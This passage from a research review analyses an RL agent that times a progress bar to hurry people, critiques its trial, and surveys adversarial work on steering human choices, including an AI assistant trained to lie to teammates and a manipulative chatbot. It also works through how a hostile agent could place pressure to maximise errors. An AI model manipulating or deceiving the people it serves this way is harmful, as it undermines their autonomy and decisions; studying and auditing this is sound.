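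Designers can also audit the agent by measuring outcomes it was not trained on. Rotter and colleagues did this for learning with a final test, and Xu and Zhang did it for the progress bar by measuring accuracy and anxiety. An audit has to stay separate from training to be useful. If designers keep adjusting the reward until the audit looks good, they are in effect training the agent on the audit, and the audit becomes another proxy.

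Even with limits and audits, someone has to choose the agent's goal. Buçinca and colleagues argue that the people who use such a system should set its objectives, not their managers. In their system, a slider for λ could be enough. A student could set it to learning when revising for an exam, and to accuracy when they only need to get something finished. This wouldn't improve the measure of learning, and people may choose badly if they misjudge how much they are learning. But they, rather than someone else, would decide how much a second of their time or a point of their anxiety counts.

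For the progress bar, these safeguards would work best for accuracy, since a computer can check every sum, and for the amount of pressure, since a designer can cap it. Protecting lasting skill would mean testing people again days later, which is slow but possible. Anxiety is the hardest to guard against through the reward, because frequent ratings are themselves a burden. An off button would probably help an anxious person more than any value of u.

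## When the agent applies pressure, and whether the timing helped

An agent rewarded only for speed made people faster. In Xu and Zhang's trial, people in the agent's group answered 5.3 percent faster with the progress bar than without it, while people whose bar was controlled by a coin toss answered only 1.1 percent faster. It is much less clear that the agent's timing caused the larger gain, because the two groups also differed in how much pressure they got and how it was spread over the session.

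### The trial

Xu and Zhang recruited 80 students, with an average age of 20, at a large public university in the United States, and lost one student's data to a technical problem. They randomly assigned half the students to the trained agent and half to the coin toss. Each student answered 100 questions with the bar available and 100 without it, and Xu and Zhang compared the two sets. Half of each group started with the bar session, so practice and tiredness should have affected both sessions about equally. After each session, the students rated their attention and anxiety on a seven-point scale and rested for two minutes.

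Pay depended first on accuracy, and speed only broke ties. The three most accurate students got $70, the next six $50, the next six $35, the next fifteen $30 and everyone else $20, before deductions for mistakes. There may have been quite a few ties, because if most students got at least 180 of their 200 questions right, about 80 people shared 21 possible scores.

Before comparing the sessions, Xu and Zhang removed every answer that took less than 0.8 seconds or more than 10 seconds, because the person might have pressed a key by accident or stopped paying attention. This is a common precaution, but here it could remove evidence that the moving bar itself distracted people. If the bar distracted a student so badly that a question took 12 seconds, they would have excluded the answer.

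### Faster answers, and little else

| Change in response time with the bar | Learned timing | Coin toss | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| In seconds | −0.297 | −0.094 | 0.014 |
| In percent | −5.3 | −1.1 | 0.025 |

Over 100 questions, learned timing saved about 30 seconds and the coin toss about 9. The groups differ by about 0.57 standard deviations of the individual changes, which means that if we picked one student at random from each group, the one with learned timing would have sped up more in about 66 percent of cases. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from 0.04 to 0.37 seconds per answer, so the real advantage over a coin toss could be trivial or quite large.

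The evidence that learned timing beats having no bar is stronger, with a gain of 5.3 percent (confidence interval 3.1 to 7.5 percent). For pressure applied by coin toss, the interval runs from 4.0 percent faster to 1.8 percent slower, so it may have had no effect.

Not everyone in the agent's group sped up. If the individual changes follow a bell curve, roughly nine of the 40 students were slower with the bar than without it. Some of these slowdowns are noise, because when a person's times vary by 30 percent from question to question, the averages of two 100-question sessions typically differ by about 4 percent even if nothing has changed. The trial's data therefore aren't enough to identify which students the bar slowed down.

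The trial found no difference in accuracy between the groups (p = 0.93), but it could have missed a small loss. If the cautious person from the drift-diffusion table became 5.3 percent faster purely by settling for less evidence, their accuracy would fall by about 0.6 percentage points. The difference between the groups has a standard error of about 0.7 points, so the trial was unlikely to detect such a loss. Over 100 questions, that loss would still cost each student an average of 60 cents, while the 30 seconds saved would be worth about 40 cents at their basic rate of pay.

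Attention ratings fell by about half a point from the first session to the second, whichever session had the bar (p < 0.001). The drop was about the same in both groups, so people did not report staying more alert with the agent than with the coin toss.

There was no overall difference in anxiety either. On one measure, the effect of the timing depended on which session came first (p = 0.016), but this is weak evidence of a real effect. That measure is each student's change as a percentage of their rating without the bar, so a rise from 1 to 2 counts as 100 percent and a rise from 6 to 7 as 17 percent. A few students who were calm without the bar can therefore dominate the average. When the change is measured in rating points, the interaction was not significant (p = 0.157). Xu and Zhang also ran 24 tests of this kind across their four outcomes, and about one would fall below 0.05 by chance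 even if the schedules and their order made no difference.

Xu and Zhang suggest that the interviews favour the agent. One student in the coin-toss group said the bar stopped them from focusing, and another participant found random pressure mainly a distraction. One woman in the agent's group felt anxious at first and then got used to the bar, which Xu and Zhang take as a possible sign that the agent adapted to her. But she said she got used to it after it had popped up a few more times, which could happen on any schedule. The interviews were informal, and Xu and Zhang do not report how many people in each group complained.

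### The schedule the agent produced

Xu and Zhang divided the bar session into five blocks of 20 questions to show when the agent applied pressure. In the coin-toss group, the bar appeared on about half the questions in every block. In the agent's group, it appeared on more than half the questions in the first block, much less often in the second, and then gradually more often until the end.

Xu and Zhang think the agent withdrew the bar when pressure made people do worse and brought it back when it didn't. They also suggest that the agent had learned in simulation that pressure causes more anxiety later in a session than at the start.

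The simulated user had neither anxiety nor any memory of earlier pressure, so the agent could hardly have learned from it that pressure becomes harder to bear as people get tired. If the agent had learned this, it should have used the bar less and less, but it used the bar more and more from the second block to the fifth.

An agent could still infer a person's mental state from their response times. *Predicting attentional lapses using response time speed in continuous performance tasks* concludes that recent response speed can distinguish good attention from bad as it happens. The experiments it examines use long, repetitive tasks in which people respond to one item after another. In some experiments, people sped up before they made mistakes or noticed their minds wandering, but larger studies failed to replicate this. If the same thing happened in mental arithmetic, an agent rewarded for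 faster responses would be rewarded for lapses in attention. This research is about attention rather than anxiety, which may speed people up or slow them down.

The agent had no record of when the bar had been on, so it could at most have learned to show the bar less often after slow answers of any kind. The idea that it withdrew the bar when pressure made people perform worse therefore can't be quite right either, though it is more plausible.

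Two more mundane explanations fit the pattern at least as well. One is that the agent had to start without data. Its observation includes the last ten response times, and at the first question there are none. Xu and Zhang do not specify what the agent receives instead. If the program fills the empty places with zeros, every student seems to have answered instantly at first, and some zeros remain until the tenth answer, halfway through the first block. The agent's reaction to those zeros could explain the high rate of pressure in that block and the drop after it.

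The other explanation is practice. Students in the agent's group got steadily faster from block to block, while those in the coin-toss group sped up at first and then slowed down. Xu and Zhang present this as a benefit of the agent's timing. But if the policy shows the bar more often when students answer quickly, the same graphs would appear because faster answers led to more pressure, not because pressure made students faster.

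Xu and Zhang could check this without recruiting more participants. The agent observes only response times, so they could run the same frozen policy on the response times from the session without the bar and record when it would have applied pressure. If the drop and the slow rise appear there too, they can't be a reaction to how people coped with the bar.

It's also doubtful that the schedule reflects long-term planning. Each training episode ran for several hundred questions, the length of one participant's full record in the earlier dataset, but the real session had only 100. If an agent eased off early to get more out of people later, the real session would end before most of the benefit arrived.

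### Why beating a coin toss is not enough

Xu and Zhang chose to compare the agent with a coin toss because response times fell 10.5 percent when the coin toss was used in 2023. In the new trial they fell 1.1 percent, and even the upper end of the confidence interval is a fall of only 4.0 percent.

Part of the gap arises because the 2023 baseline left gains from practice in the figure. The new trial's baseline, a full session without the bar, is much better. Luck probably explains some of the rest. The seven people in the 2023 coin-toss group did best of four small groups, and a group that comes first partly by chance will usually do worse the next time. The coin toss no longer looks hard to beat.

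A constant bar might have been a stronger comparison, but Xu and Zhang did not test it again. In 2023 it was followed by a 5.4 percent fall, almost the same as the agent's 5.3 percent. The two figures use different baselines, so they don't show that the schedules are equally good, but they are close enough that the trial should have included a constant bar, which needs no training and no data about the person.

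The comparison with the coin toss also mixes several differences, any of which could have made people faster. The agent fitted its schedule to each person's response times, which is the difference of interest, but it also showed the bar a different number of times, and it front-loaded the pressure and then built it up again.

The amount of pressure probably can't explain the agent's whole 5.3 percent gain. Using a coin toss to decide when to show the bar put it on half the questions and gained 1.1 percent. If the bar helps equally on every question, showing it on all of them would gain 2.2 percent, well short of 5.3. But this argument depends on the 1.1 percent being accurate. If the coin toss really gains 4.0 percent, the agent could reach 5.3 just by showing the bar on two-thirds of the questions.

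How often the bar appears and disappears could matter too. With a coin toss, it changes between one question and the next about half the time, or roughly 50 times in a session. The agent bases its choices on averages and recent times that change gradually, so its bars may come in longer runs. Runs of five would mean about 20 changes. A bar that keeps appearing and disappearing is distracting, as one student complained, so the agent could have won simply by switching less. A program that turned the bar on for ten questions and off for ten would have the same advantage.

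### Replaying someone else's schedule

A yoked control would isolate the effect of fitting the bar's timing to the individual student. The agent times the bar for one student as usual, and the program records all 100 of its choices. A second student then gets the same sequence, regardless of their own answers. Both students see the bar equally often and at the same points in the session, but only the first student's schedule responds to how they are doing.

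Shuffling the recorded choices before replaying them gives another useful group, because it keeps the number of bars but destroys their order. These invented results show how to read the comparisons:

| Schedule | Same number of bars as the agent's | Same order | Responds to the person | Invented gain in speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own | Yes | Yes | Yes | 5.3% |
| Exact copy of another student's | Yes | Yes | No | 4.8% |
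| Shuffled copy of another student's | Yes | No | No | 2.0% |
| Coin toss | No | No | No | 1.1% |

In this example, fitting the pressure to the person accounts for 0.5 points, the order of the pressure for 2.8 and the amount for 0.9. If the real results looked like this, a designer could use the agent to find one good schedule, then give it to everybody without monitoring their response times.

Education researchers test adaptive help with yoked controls, in which a second student receives a copy of the help given to the first. *Effects of adaptive scaffolding on performance, cognitive load and engagement* points out that the copied help may happen to suit the second student too, which weakens the test. This would be a serious problem if the agent gives nearly everyone the same schedule. The trial would then find no difference even if a badly matched schedule did harm. Finding no difference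 would still be the right answer for someone deciding whether to use the agent, because an agent that treats everyone alike has no need to observe them.

Such a trial would have to be bigger. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the full 4.2-point difference between the agent and the coin toss, researchers would need about 60 people in each group. If the fit to the person accounts for only half of that difference, they would need about 235 in each group.

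Researchers could use fewer participants by comparing people with themselves. In one experiment in *Control over sampling boosts numerical evidence processing in human decisions from experience*, people made choices based on samples of numbers. Half of them later watched replays of sequences they had produced themselves, and none of this half reported noticing. Researchers could likewise replay the agent's schedule for a student to the same student in a later session. But the replay always comes second, when people are more practised and more tired. To control for this, other students would have to start with someone else's schedule.

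A delay avoids this problem. *Gaze-based attention refocusing training in virtual reality for adult attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder* describes a trial in which a virtual-reality system tracked people's eyes and signaled them when their gaze suggested they had lost focus. In a control condition, the same signal came 20 to 30 seconds late. For the progress bar, the program could delay each of the agent's choices by five questions, or about 25 seconds. The student would get almost the same schedule, slightly out of step with their answers. If they sped up just as much with the delay as without it, the exact timing wouldn't matter. This test would work better for brief lapses of attention than for slow changes such as tiredness, since someone who is tired now will probably still be tired 25 seconds later.

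Szafir and Mutlu's study of the storytelling robot went part of the way, since it equalized the number of cues but not their order.

### Learned schedules in teaching

The closest evidence on learned timing comes from education. In 1962, Richard Smallwood wrote a doctoral thesis about a teaching machine that used past results to decide what to present next, and he tried it on students. By 2019, researchers had published at least 36 experiments that used some form of reinforcement learning to order lessons or exercises and compared it with simpler methods. In 21 of them, students learned significantly more, or faster, with a learned order than with every alternative.

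But the learned orders were often compared with weak alternatives. Among the experiments that found a benefit, 71 percent had compared the learned order only with random order or with other learned orders that had not been shown to work, versus 35 percent of those that found no benefit. Learned orders did best where psychologists already understood the problem. They won in 11 of 14 experiments on material such as foreign vocabulary, for which there are good models of how people forget, but had no clear wins in experiments on topics that build on each other, such as fractions.

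Some of the unsuccessful experiments had used a single model of the student, which overestimated how well the learned order would work. Xu and Zhang also trained their agent with one simulated user, and it did about twice as well with that user as with people. They also compared the agent with random timing. Their result is about what the earlier experiments would suggest, and it doesn't show whether the agent would beat a sensible timing rule.

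A recent education trial was much larger and used a more realistic comparison. In *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) taught Python to high-school students in Taipei for five months. Everyone had the same lessons and chatbot tutor. For half the students, the practice problems in each module went from easy to hard. For the others, an algorithm chose the difficulty of each problem. It kept a running estimate of how much the student knew and how fast they were learning, based partly on their chatbot conversations and code attempts. It then simulated many possible sequences of problems and picked the first problem of the best one.

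On a written exam without AI, the 770 students in the analysis scored 0.15 standard deviations higher with the learned order (p < 0.05). Beginners gained 0.215 standard deviations, and students who already knew some Python gained practically nothing.

This is better evidence than the progress-bar trial, because the alternative was ordinary teaching practice and the exam measured something people care about. But it leaves the same question open. Students with the learned order got harder problems on average and spent more time on the platform. Chung and colleagues argue that difficulty can't explain the gain, but they rely on a pilot of 28 students, too few to settle it. Giving some students a sequence chosen for a classmate would show how much of the gain came from fitting the problems to the student.

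### Messages at the right moment

Phone messages are more like the progress bar, since an algorithm decides when to interrupt people and what to show them. *A Personalized Exercise Assistant using Reinforcement Learning (PEARL)* (Lee, Hegde and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest trial, which sent messages encouraging people to walk, much as HeartSteps does. The trial enrolled 13,463 Fitbit users, and the analysis covered the 7,711 who met the criteria and had enough step data. One group got no messages. The other three got one message a day for 60 days, on one of six themes, at either 6 a.m. or 3 p.m. For the random group, the theme and time were random. For the fixed group, a hand-written rule chose them from people's survey answers about what stopped them from exercising and when they preferred to get messages. For the last group, a learning algorithm chose among the 12 combinations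 of theme and time, and its reward was how much people walked in the next 24 hours compared with their usual level.

| Extra steps a day with the learning algorithm | Month 1 | Month 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Compared with no messages | 296 (p = 0.0002) | 210 (p = 0.012) |
| Compared with random messages | 218 (p = 0.005) | 147 (adjusted p = 0.195) |
| Compared with the fixed rule | 238 (p = 0.002) | 135 (adjusted p = 0.195) |

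People were walking about 5,600 steps a day beforehand, so the advantage over random messages was about 4 percent in the first month and under 3 percent in the second. Lee and colleagues had planned to judge the trial by four comparisons in the second month, and none of them was significant. The abstract of the version that the *Journal of Medical Internet Research* accepted in August 2026 (Lee, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) makes the results look better. It reports the first month's gains over all three groups, but for the second month only the comparison with no messages, which was not one of the four planned comparisons.

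Even so, all three message groups in PEARL got one message a day, so unlike in the progress-bar trial, a difference between them can't come from the number of messages. It probably came largely from the content, since there were only two possible times and the algorithm sent just 7 percent more of its messages in the afternoon than expected by chance. PEARL is decent evidence that learning which message to send helps for a while, but it provides very little evidence about timing.

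PEARL's results also count against two assumptions in Xu and Zhang's work. They criticize simple strategies as "myopic", but PEARL's algorithm considered only the next 24 hours and still did better than the alternatives in the first month. The fixed rule, based on a well-known theory of behaviour and people's own preferences, did no better than random messages, so a hand-written rule can also be a weak baseline. Lee and colleagues attribute the rule's poor performance partly to messages that assumed people had pavements or stairs nearby.

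A trial of mental-health messages was less encouraging. *Personalizing a mental health texting intervention using reinforcement learning* (Arévalo Avalos, Rosales and colleagues, 2025) tested a 60-day programme called StayWell on 1,121 adults. For one group, an algorithm chose each day between six kinds of advice or no advice, and between three times of day, to try to improve the person's mood ratings. A second group got random choices, and a third was only asked about their mood. Depression and anxiety scores fell by about a quarter overall, with no significant difference between the groups (p = 0.234 for depression and 0.053 for anxiety). The algorithm did do better than random choices among people with milder depression, but Arévalo Avalos and colleagues only looked for this after the main result was negative.

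They suggest that the algorithm may not have had enough data, which seems right. It learned about each person only from that person's own ratings. With six kinds of advice at three times of day, plus the option of sending nothing, it had 19 choices to compare in 60 days, or about three tries for each. Xu and Zhang avoided this problem by training one policy for everyone in simulation, but that policy depends on the simulated user.

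Timing alone can be easier to learn when an algorithm can check whether it chose the right moment. *Learning When to Intervene on Habitual Behaviors* (2026) describes prompts about toothbrushing, which are most useful shortly before a person brushes. In preliminary results from a trial that is still running, prompts timed by a learning algorithm matched people's brushing times better than prompts at fixed times the users had given. This shows that an algorithm can predict a habit, but not yet that better-timed prompts improve brushing. The progress bar has no comparable event to predict, because the right moment is whenever pressure would help, and nobody can observe that directly.

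### How large is the benefit?

| Trial | People compared | Learned schedule compared with | Advantage in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress bar, response time | 79 | Coin toss | 0.57 |
| PEARL, steps in month 1 | 3,895 | Random messages | 0.11 |
| PEARL, steps in month 2 | 3,895 | Random messages | 0.07 (not significant) |
| StayWell, depression | 635 | Random messages | 0.13 (not significant) |
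| StayWell, anxiety | 635 | Random messages | 0.18 (not significant overall) |
| Taipei Python course, exam | 770 | Easy to hard | 0.15 |

These figures are only roughly comparable, because those for the progress bar and StayWell are based on the standard deviation of people's individual changes, while the others are based on the standard deviation of their step counts or exam scores.

The progress bar had a larger effect, which may be real, since a bar on the screen acts within seconds, while a message about walking has to compete with the rest of someone's day. But small trials tend to exaggerate the effects they find. With 40 people in each group, a benefit is statistically significant only if it looks large, at about 0.45 standard deviations or more. A repeat of the trial would probably find a smaller advantage over the coin toss, and the advantage over a yoked control would probably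 be smaller still.

Xu and Zhang could also have tested letting people control the bar themselves. In 1972, the psychologist Richard Atkinson compared ways of choosing which German words students should practise. Compared with a random order, students did 108 percent better when an algorithm that modelled their learning chose the words, and 53 percent better when they chose the words themselves. Students therefore got about half of the algorithm's advantage without being modelled. If a button for turning the bar on and off worked as well as that, only the other half of the agent's benefit could justify observing people and training the agent.

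## The same method used against the person

Xu and Zhang fitted a model to people's answers, trained an agent on the model and then applied the agent to real people. None of these steps requires the goal to be good for the person. Five years earlier, in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (*PNAS*, 2020), Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan had used the same steps to make people favour one of two equally good options, make more errors and give up money. They hoped that knowing the weak points in human choice would help people detect and avoid attacks.

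### Rewards that people never find

In the first experiment, people chose between two squares on a screen 100 times. After each choice, a smiley face meant they had earned a cent, and a sad face meant they had earned nothing. Before each choice, a program decided whether to put a reward on the left, the right, both or neither. Over the session it had to put exactly 25 rewards on each side. In training, the program, which Dezfouli and colleagues call the adversary, scored a point whenever a simulated person chose one particular side, the target.

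The simulated person was a small recurrent neural network, fitted to the choices of 484 people who had done the task under ordinary reward schedules. A recurrent network carries a summary of past choices and rewards from one choice to the next, a memory that Xu and Zhang's simulated user lacks. In the real sessions, the network ran alongside each person, and the adversary's observation included the network's summary of that person's history.

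The 157 people who faced the adversary chose the target 70 percent of the time, compared with 76.4 percent in simulation. Measured from an even split, the effect on real people was about three quarters of the simulated effect. For Xu and Zhang's agent, the effect on real people was about half of the simulated effect.

The adversary could do this even though both sides had equal rewards, because people learn only about the side they pick and don't see the rewards they miss on the other. It mostly placed the target's rewards on turns when the person was likely to pick the target. It also placed the other side's rewards on those turns, when the person would miss them.

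Suppose each side has 25 rewards over 100 turns, and someone picks the target on 70 of them. If the rewards fell at random, this person would find one on about a quarter of their turns, whichever side they picked. Now suppose that 22 of the target's rewards and 20 of the other side's fall on turns when the person picks the target. The person then finds 22 rewards in 70 picks of the target (31 percent) and 5 in 30 picks of the other side (17 percent). Every smiley and sad face is accurate, but someone who kept perfect records would still conclude that the target gives rewards nearly twice as often.

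This works only once the person has started to favour the target. In one simulation, the adversary began with an unbroken run of rewards on the target. Once the person had settled there, the adversary spaced the rewards out, which saved some for later without driving the person away. If the person chose something else, the adversary briefly made rewards on the target more frequent again.

These tactics depended on having the right model of the learner, so an attacker with a poor model of people would gain little from them. Dezfouli and colleagues also trained an adversary against Q-learning, a standard model in which a learner keeps a running estimate of each option's reward and usually picks the option with the higher estimate. This adversary got Q-learners to choose the target option 73.4 percent of the time, but simulated humans only 58.1 percent of the time. The adversary trained on human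 data got Q-learners to choose the target 55.2 percent of the time.

### Stop signals and a trust game

The second experiment is closer to the progress bar, because the adversary controlled only when a signal appeared. People saw 350 shapes and had to press the space bar for a common one, such as an orange circle, but not for a rare one, such as a blue triangle. The rare shape was the stop signal, and it made up one in ten of the shapes. The adversary could choose where in the sequence the stop signals appeared but not how many there were, and its reward was the number of mistakes people made.

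This adversary received no information about the person, only the position in the session and the number of signals of each kind so far. Through timing alone, it still led the 139 people who faced it to make 11.7 errors on average, 23 percent more than the 9.5 average when the stop signals came at random (p < 0.001).

The adversary put more of the stop signals towards the end, when people in the training data had been more likely to press by mistake. It didn't put them all there, probably because people can stay alert for one short stretch.

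The comparison has two weaknesses. The people with random stop signals seem to be the 770 whose data went into the model, so Dezfouli and colleagues recruited the two groups at different times and did not assign people to them at random. They also excluded anyone with 32 or more errors. If the adversary pushed some people over that limit, the analysis left out the people the adversary harmed most, and the real effect was larger than the reported one.

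The third experiment shows most clearly that the method is indifferent to its goal. It was a trust game with ten rounds. In each round a person received 20 units, worth a cent each, and could send some of them to a trustee. The experimenters tripled whatever the person sent, and the trustee chose how much to send back. Dezfouli and colleagues fitted a model to 232 people who had played against random repayments, then trained two trustees on it. One received a reward in every round equal to

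3 × investment − repayment

which is simply what it earned. The other received nothing until the last round, and then

−| trustee's total − person's total |

which is highest when both sides finish with the same amount.

The selfish trustee, tested on 209 people, repaid generously at first and then cut its repayments sharply, repaying nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more than a random trustee or the fair one. The fair trustee, tested on 155 people, left a smaller gap in earnings than either of the others. It too made large repayments early, to encourage people to invest more. For example, if someone invests 10 units, the trustee receives 30, and returning 10 leaves both sides with 20 for the round.

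Both trustees had the same actions and learned from the same model of people. A designer can turn a fair trustee into a selfish one by changing one line of the program and retraining it, without collecting new data.

### Psychology against mathematics

The task with two squares came from a contest. Dan and Loewenstein (2019), in *From choice architecture to choice engineering*, invited researchers to submit reward schedules that would steer people towards one side, again with 25 rewards on each. The contest tested whether mathematical models of choice could do this better than psychological rules of thumb, such as putting the target's rewards first because first impressions last. To help entrants, the organisers released data from more than 500 people, described on the competition page *Model Calibration (prior to the competition)*. Dezfouli and colleagues built their simulated humans with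 data from the same project, so people who had clicked on squares for an ordinary experiment supplied the data an adversary needed to steer others.

The contest had two tracks, with separate winners. Entrants in the static track fixed the whole schedule in advance, while those in the dynamic track submitted a program that could respond to each person's choices. The organisers tested the entries on 3,521 people, assigning more participants to the schedules that were doing well.

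Two papers from 2025 draw opposite lessons from the results. Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein (2025), in *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models*, conclude that mathematical models worked best. Hebrew University's *Beyond intuition* (2025) reports that the winning schedule came from CATIE, a model that combines several habits of choice, including sticking with the same option and following recent trends. That schedule did significantly better than those based on Q-learning or intuition.

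Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025), in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*, report that the best entry of all used no such model. Their program, RaCaS, relies on the idea that people like a pattern they can follow. At first, every second click on the target earns a reward, then every third, every fourth and every fifth. If the person tries the other side, the pattern breaks off and resumes only when they commit to the target again. The other side's rewards mostly appear at moments when the person is busy confirming the pattern, or near the end. The 262 people who faced RaCaS chose the target 69.8 percent of the time. (Shani-Narkiss and colleagues also give the number of participants as 3,259, which is exactly what remains when these 262 are taken away from 3,521.)

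The two papers disagree about the overall winner largely because one is about fixed schedules, like the CATIE one, while the other includes RaCaS, a program that reacted to every click. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues compared their two versions of RaCaS with the best fixed schedule, presumably the CATIE one, which scored about 65 percent judging by their confidence intervals. They had also entered a fixed schedule of their own, based on psychological principles. *Behind RaCaS*, their account of the contest, reports that it reached roughly 64 percent, not significantly different from the winner of the static track.

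Dezfouli and colleagues' adversary was not in the contest, but it faced the same task under the same limits and for the same pay. Adding it fills in the missing combination:

| Basis of the schedule | Fixed in advance | Responds to the person |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical or neural model of choice | about 65% (CATIE) | 70% (Dezfouli and colleagues) |
| Psychological principle | about 64% | 69.8% (RaCaS) |

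The columns differ by about five points, similar to the gain Dan and Loewenstein found in simulation, where a fixed schedule reached 64 percent against a Q-learner and a responsive one reached 70 percent. The rows hardly differ, so the case for mathematical models over psychology is weaker than Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein suggest, at least for this task. Their schedule may have beaten the intuitive ones as a group, but a good intuitive schedule came very close. All four entries in the table are strong, though, and a careless designer might do much worse with either approach. In Dan and Loewenstein's simulations, a schedule built on the wrong model got only 53 percent, less than the 55 percent from simply putting the target's rewards first.

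In the table, a fixed schedule moves people about 15 points from an even split without observing any of them, and responding to each person adds only about five more. Privacy protections that stop a program from observing its users would therefore leave roughly three quarters of the steering in place.

The people who faced RaCaS earned about 25 cents in rewards, which is what random clicking would bring. Those who split their choices fairly evenly found 28 rewards on average, compared with 24.6 for the rest, because they came across more of the rewards on the other side. Sticking to the pattern probably cost people three or four cents.

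### Looking for steering in the logs

If steering leaves traces in a person's behaviour, an outsider might find them without access to the program. In *Attractor Inversion*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, George, Iyer and colleagues propose an audit of this kind. They fit a recurrent network with only four internal units to a log of someone's choices and the rewards that followed. They then calculate the state the network would settle into, called a fixed point, if the same thing kept happening, for example if the person kept choosing one option and getting no reward.

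For that example, the fixed point was −0.24 in ordinary data and 1.11 in data from people facing an adversary. If these values are log-odds of choosing the option again, they correspond to probabilities of 44 percent and 75 percent. People steered by the adversary kept choosing an option that had stopped giving rewards. This makes sense, because the adversary in the two-squares task taught people that a gap between rewards on the target was no reason to leave.

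George and colleagues describe the finding differently in the paper's two published abstracts. In one, they write that adversaries reshape the "entire attractor landscape" of people's decisions. In the other, they report that the fixed points for unrewarded choices moved significantly in the two-option task, but those for rewarded choices did not (p = 0.396). The second, narrower description fits the numbers better.

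A large shift in a fixed point also does not necessarily mean a large shift in behaviour. In the task with stop signals, the fixed point for those signals went from −2.81 to 1.32, but Dezfouli and colleagues found only 2.2 extra errors in 350 shapes. The calculation assumes an endless run of stop signals, which nobody in that task faces.

George and colleagues very probably used Dezfouli and colleagues' records, which are public. The abstracts don't name a source, but both papers use the same two tasks, and George and colleagues set out to replace the type of network that Dezfouli and colleagues used. They call their audit deployable, but the evidence they summarise comes from these laboratory tasks and includes no trial on a live system.

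They also claim that an auditor could predict who is susceptible before any steering begins, with a correlation of −0.60 between a person's baseline and their susceptibility. About 36 percent of people were resistant. The correlation may be much less informative than it looks. The units of the reported slope suggest that susceptibility means the change in a person's fixed point, in which case the baseline is part of both quantities:

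change = final value − baseline

If people's baselines were unrelated to their final values, each extra unit of baseline would reduce the change by one unit, giving a slope of −1. The reported slope is −0.86. On this reading, someone who starts one unit higher finishes only 0.14 units higher, so the baseline hardly predicts the final value.

If the data are from Dezfouli and colleagues, who recruited different people for the ordinary and adversarial sessions, nobody in the adversarial sessions was recorded before the steering began. George and colleagues would have had to estimate each person's baseline another way, and testing the prediction would require a new experiment that follows the same people from one condition to the other.

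An audit of individuals would raise too many false alarms. Suppose an auditor flags everyone outside the range that covers 95 percent of ordinary users. If a service has 10,000 users and steers 100 of them, the audit might correctly flag 60 of the 100. It would also flag about 495 of the other 9,900, so only 11 percent of the people flagged would be victims. An audit of a whole service looks more promising. If a program steered everybody and the audit flagged 60 percent of users instead of the usual 5 percent, an auditor could tell from a few dozen logs that something had changed users' behaviour. The auditor would still have to rule out innocent causes, since people also become loyal to an option that really is better.

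### A progress bar with the goal reversed

Reversing the sign of Xu and Zhang's reward would train the regulation agent to slow people down. With their simulated user, the agent would probably do best by leaving the bar off, because the bar speeds that user up on average. People would then be no worse off than without it.

Xu and Zhang's simulated user does not make more errors under time pressure. An attacker who wanted people to get sums wrong would first need one that does, and unfortunately so would a designer who wanted to protect accuracy.

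Here is what an attacker could do with one, using invented numbers. A session has 80 easy questions and 20 hard ones. The bar raises the chance of an error by 1 percentage point on an easy question and by 10 points on a hard one. Every schedule shows the bar 50 times:

| Where the 50 bars go | Extra errors per session |
|---|---|
| Easy questions only | 0.5 |
| Half of each kind, as with a coin toss | 1.4 |
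| All 20 hard questions and 30 easy ones | 2.3 |

With the same model of the person and the same amount of pressure, the agent causes more than four times as many extra errors when that is its goal. It would need to observe how hard each question is, which Xu and Zhang's agent does not do.

This weakens the case for protecting people by capping the number of bars. If the cap fell from 50 bars to 20, a hostile agent could put all 20 on the hard questions and still cause 2.0 extra errors. Dezfouli and colleagues' adversaries steered people under caps of this kind in two of the three experiments, where they could not change the number of rewards or stop signals. A cap protects people better if it also limits where the agent can put the bars. With 20 bars spread evenly over easy and hard questions, the extra errors drop to about 0.6.

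Other parts of the adversarial research apply less well to the progress bar. The two-squares trick depends on rewards that people never discover, but the bar doesn't hide any information about which answer is right. Moving stop signals around is a better comparison because it exploits lapses of attention, though it changes the task itself, while the bar is only shown alongside the task.

The stakes in these experiments were also tiny. People received 40 cents for taking part and could earn at most 50 cents more in the two-squares task, while mistakes with the stop signals cost them nothing. Xu and Zhang's participants lost a dollar for every wrong answer, and people with more at stake may guard against errors more carefully. The sessions were also short. Longer sessions would give people more time to notice that something was wrong but also give a responsive agent more data about each person,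 and it's hard to guess which would matter more.

Later studies have moved beyond simple choices. In *Learning to Lie*, Musaffar and colleagues (2026) put an AI assistant into a team with three people answering trivia questions. The assistant learned a model of how its teammates' trust changed, then used it to harm the team's decisions. A model taken from the psychological literature did nearly as well as one fitted to data, much as in the contest. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), people discussing emotional problems shifted towards harmful options in 42.3 percent of cases with a manipulative chatbot and 12.8 percent with a neutral one. Those decisions are closer to ordinary life than tasks with coloured squares, but the chatbot influenced people through conversation. None of these studies trained an agent to apply time pressure so that people would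 do worse, so the size of that effect is unknown.

A hostile progress bar would be easier to detect than hidden rewards if someone recorded when it appeared. In the example with 50 bars, the bar appears above all 20 hard questions. If a coin toss decided whether to show the bar on each question, this would happen about once in a million sessions, so an auditor could detect the pattern from a single log without a model of the person. An agent might favour the hard questions only slightly, and the auditor would then need logs from many people. The auditor would also need to know which questions were hard, and an employer or shop running the program would have little reason to share the logs or this information.

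## Autonomy and what a person's consent covers

The designer of a regulation agent could wrong people by hurrying them without their agreement, even if they work faster, stay calm and are just as accurate. The concern is their autonomy, meaning that they direct their own actions by aims and reasons they accept as theirs.

Autonomy is different from welfare, which is how well someone's life goes. A person who turns off a helpful progress bar because they prefer their own pace takes about half a minute longer per 100 questions but keeps control over how they work. If an employer secretly speeds a person up, that person may earn more but has had no say in it.

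The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* separates autonomy from the freedom to act. In the experiment with two squares, people could choose either square on every turn, but the adversary still drew 70 percent of their choices to its target. The progress bar also leaves every option available. The entry further separates autonomy over a particular choice from autonomy over a whole life. A bar that appears during a 25-minute experiment hardly affects the second kind, but one that appears throughout every working day might.

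### Wanting to be hurried

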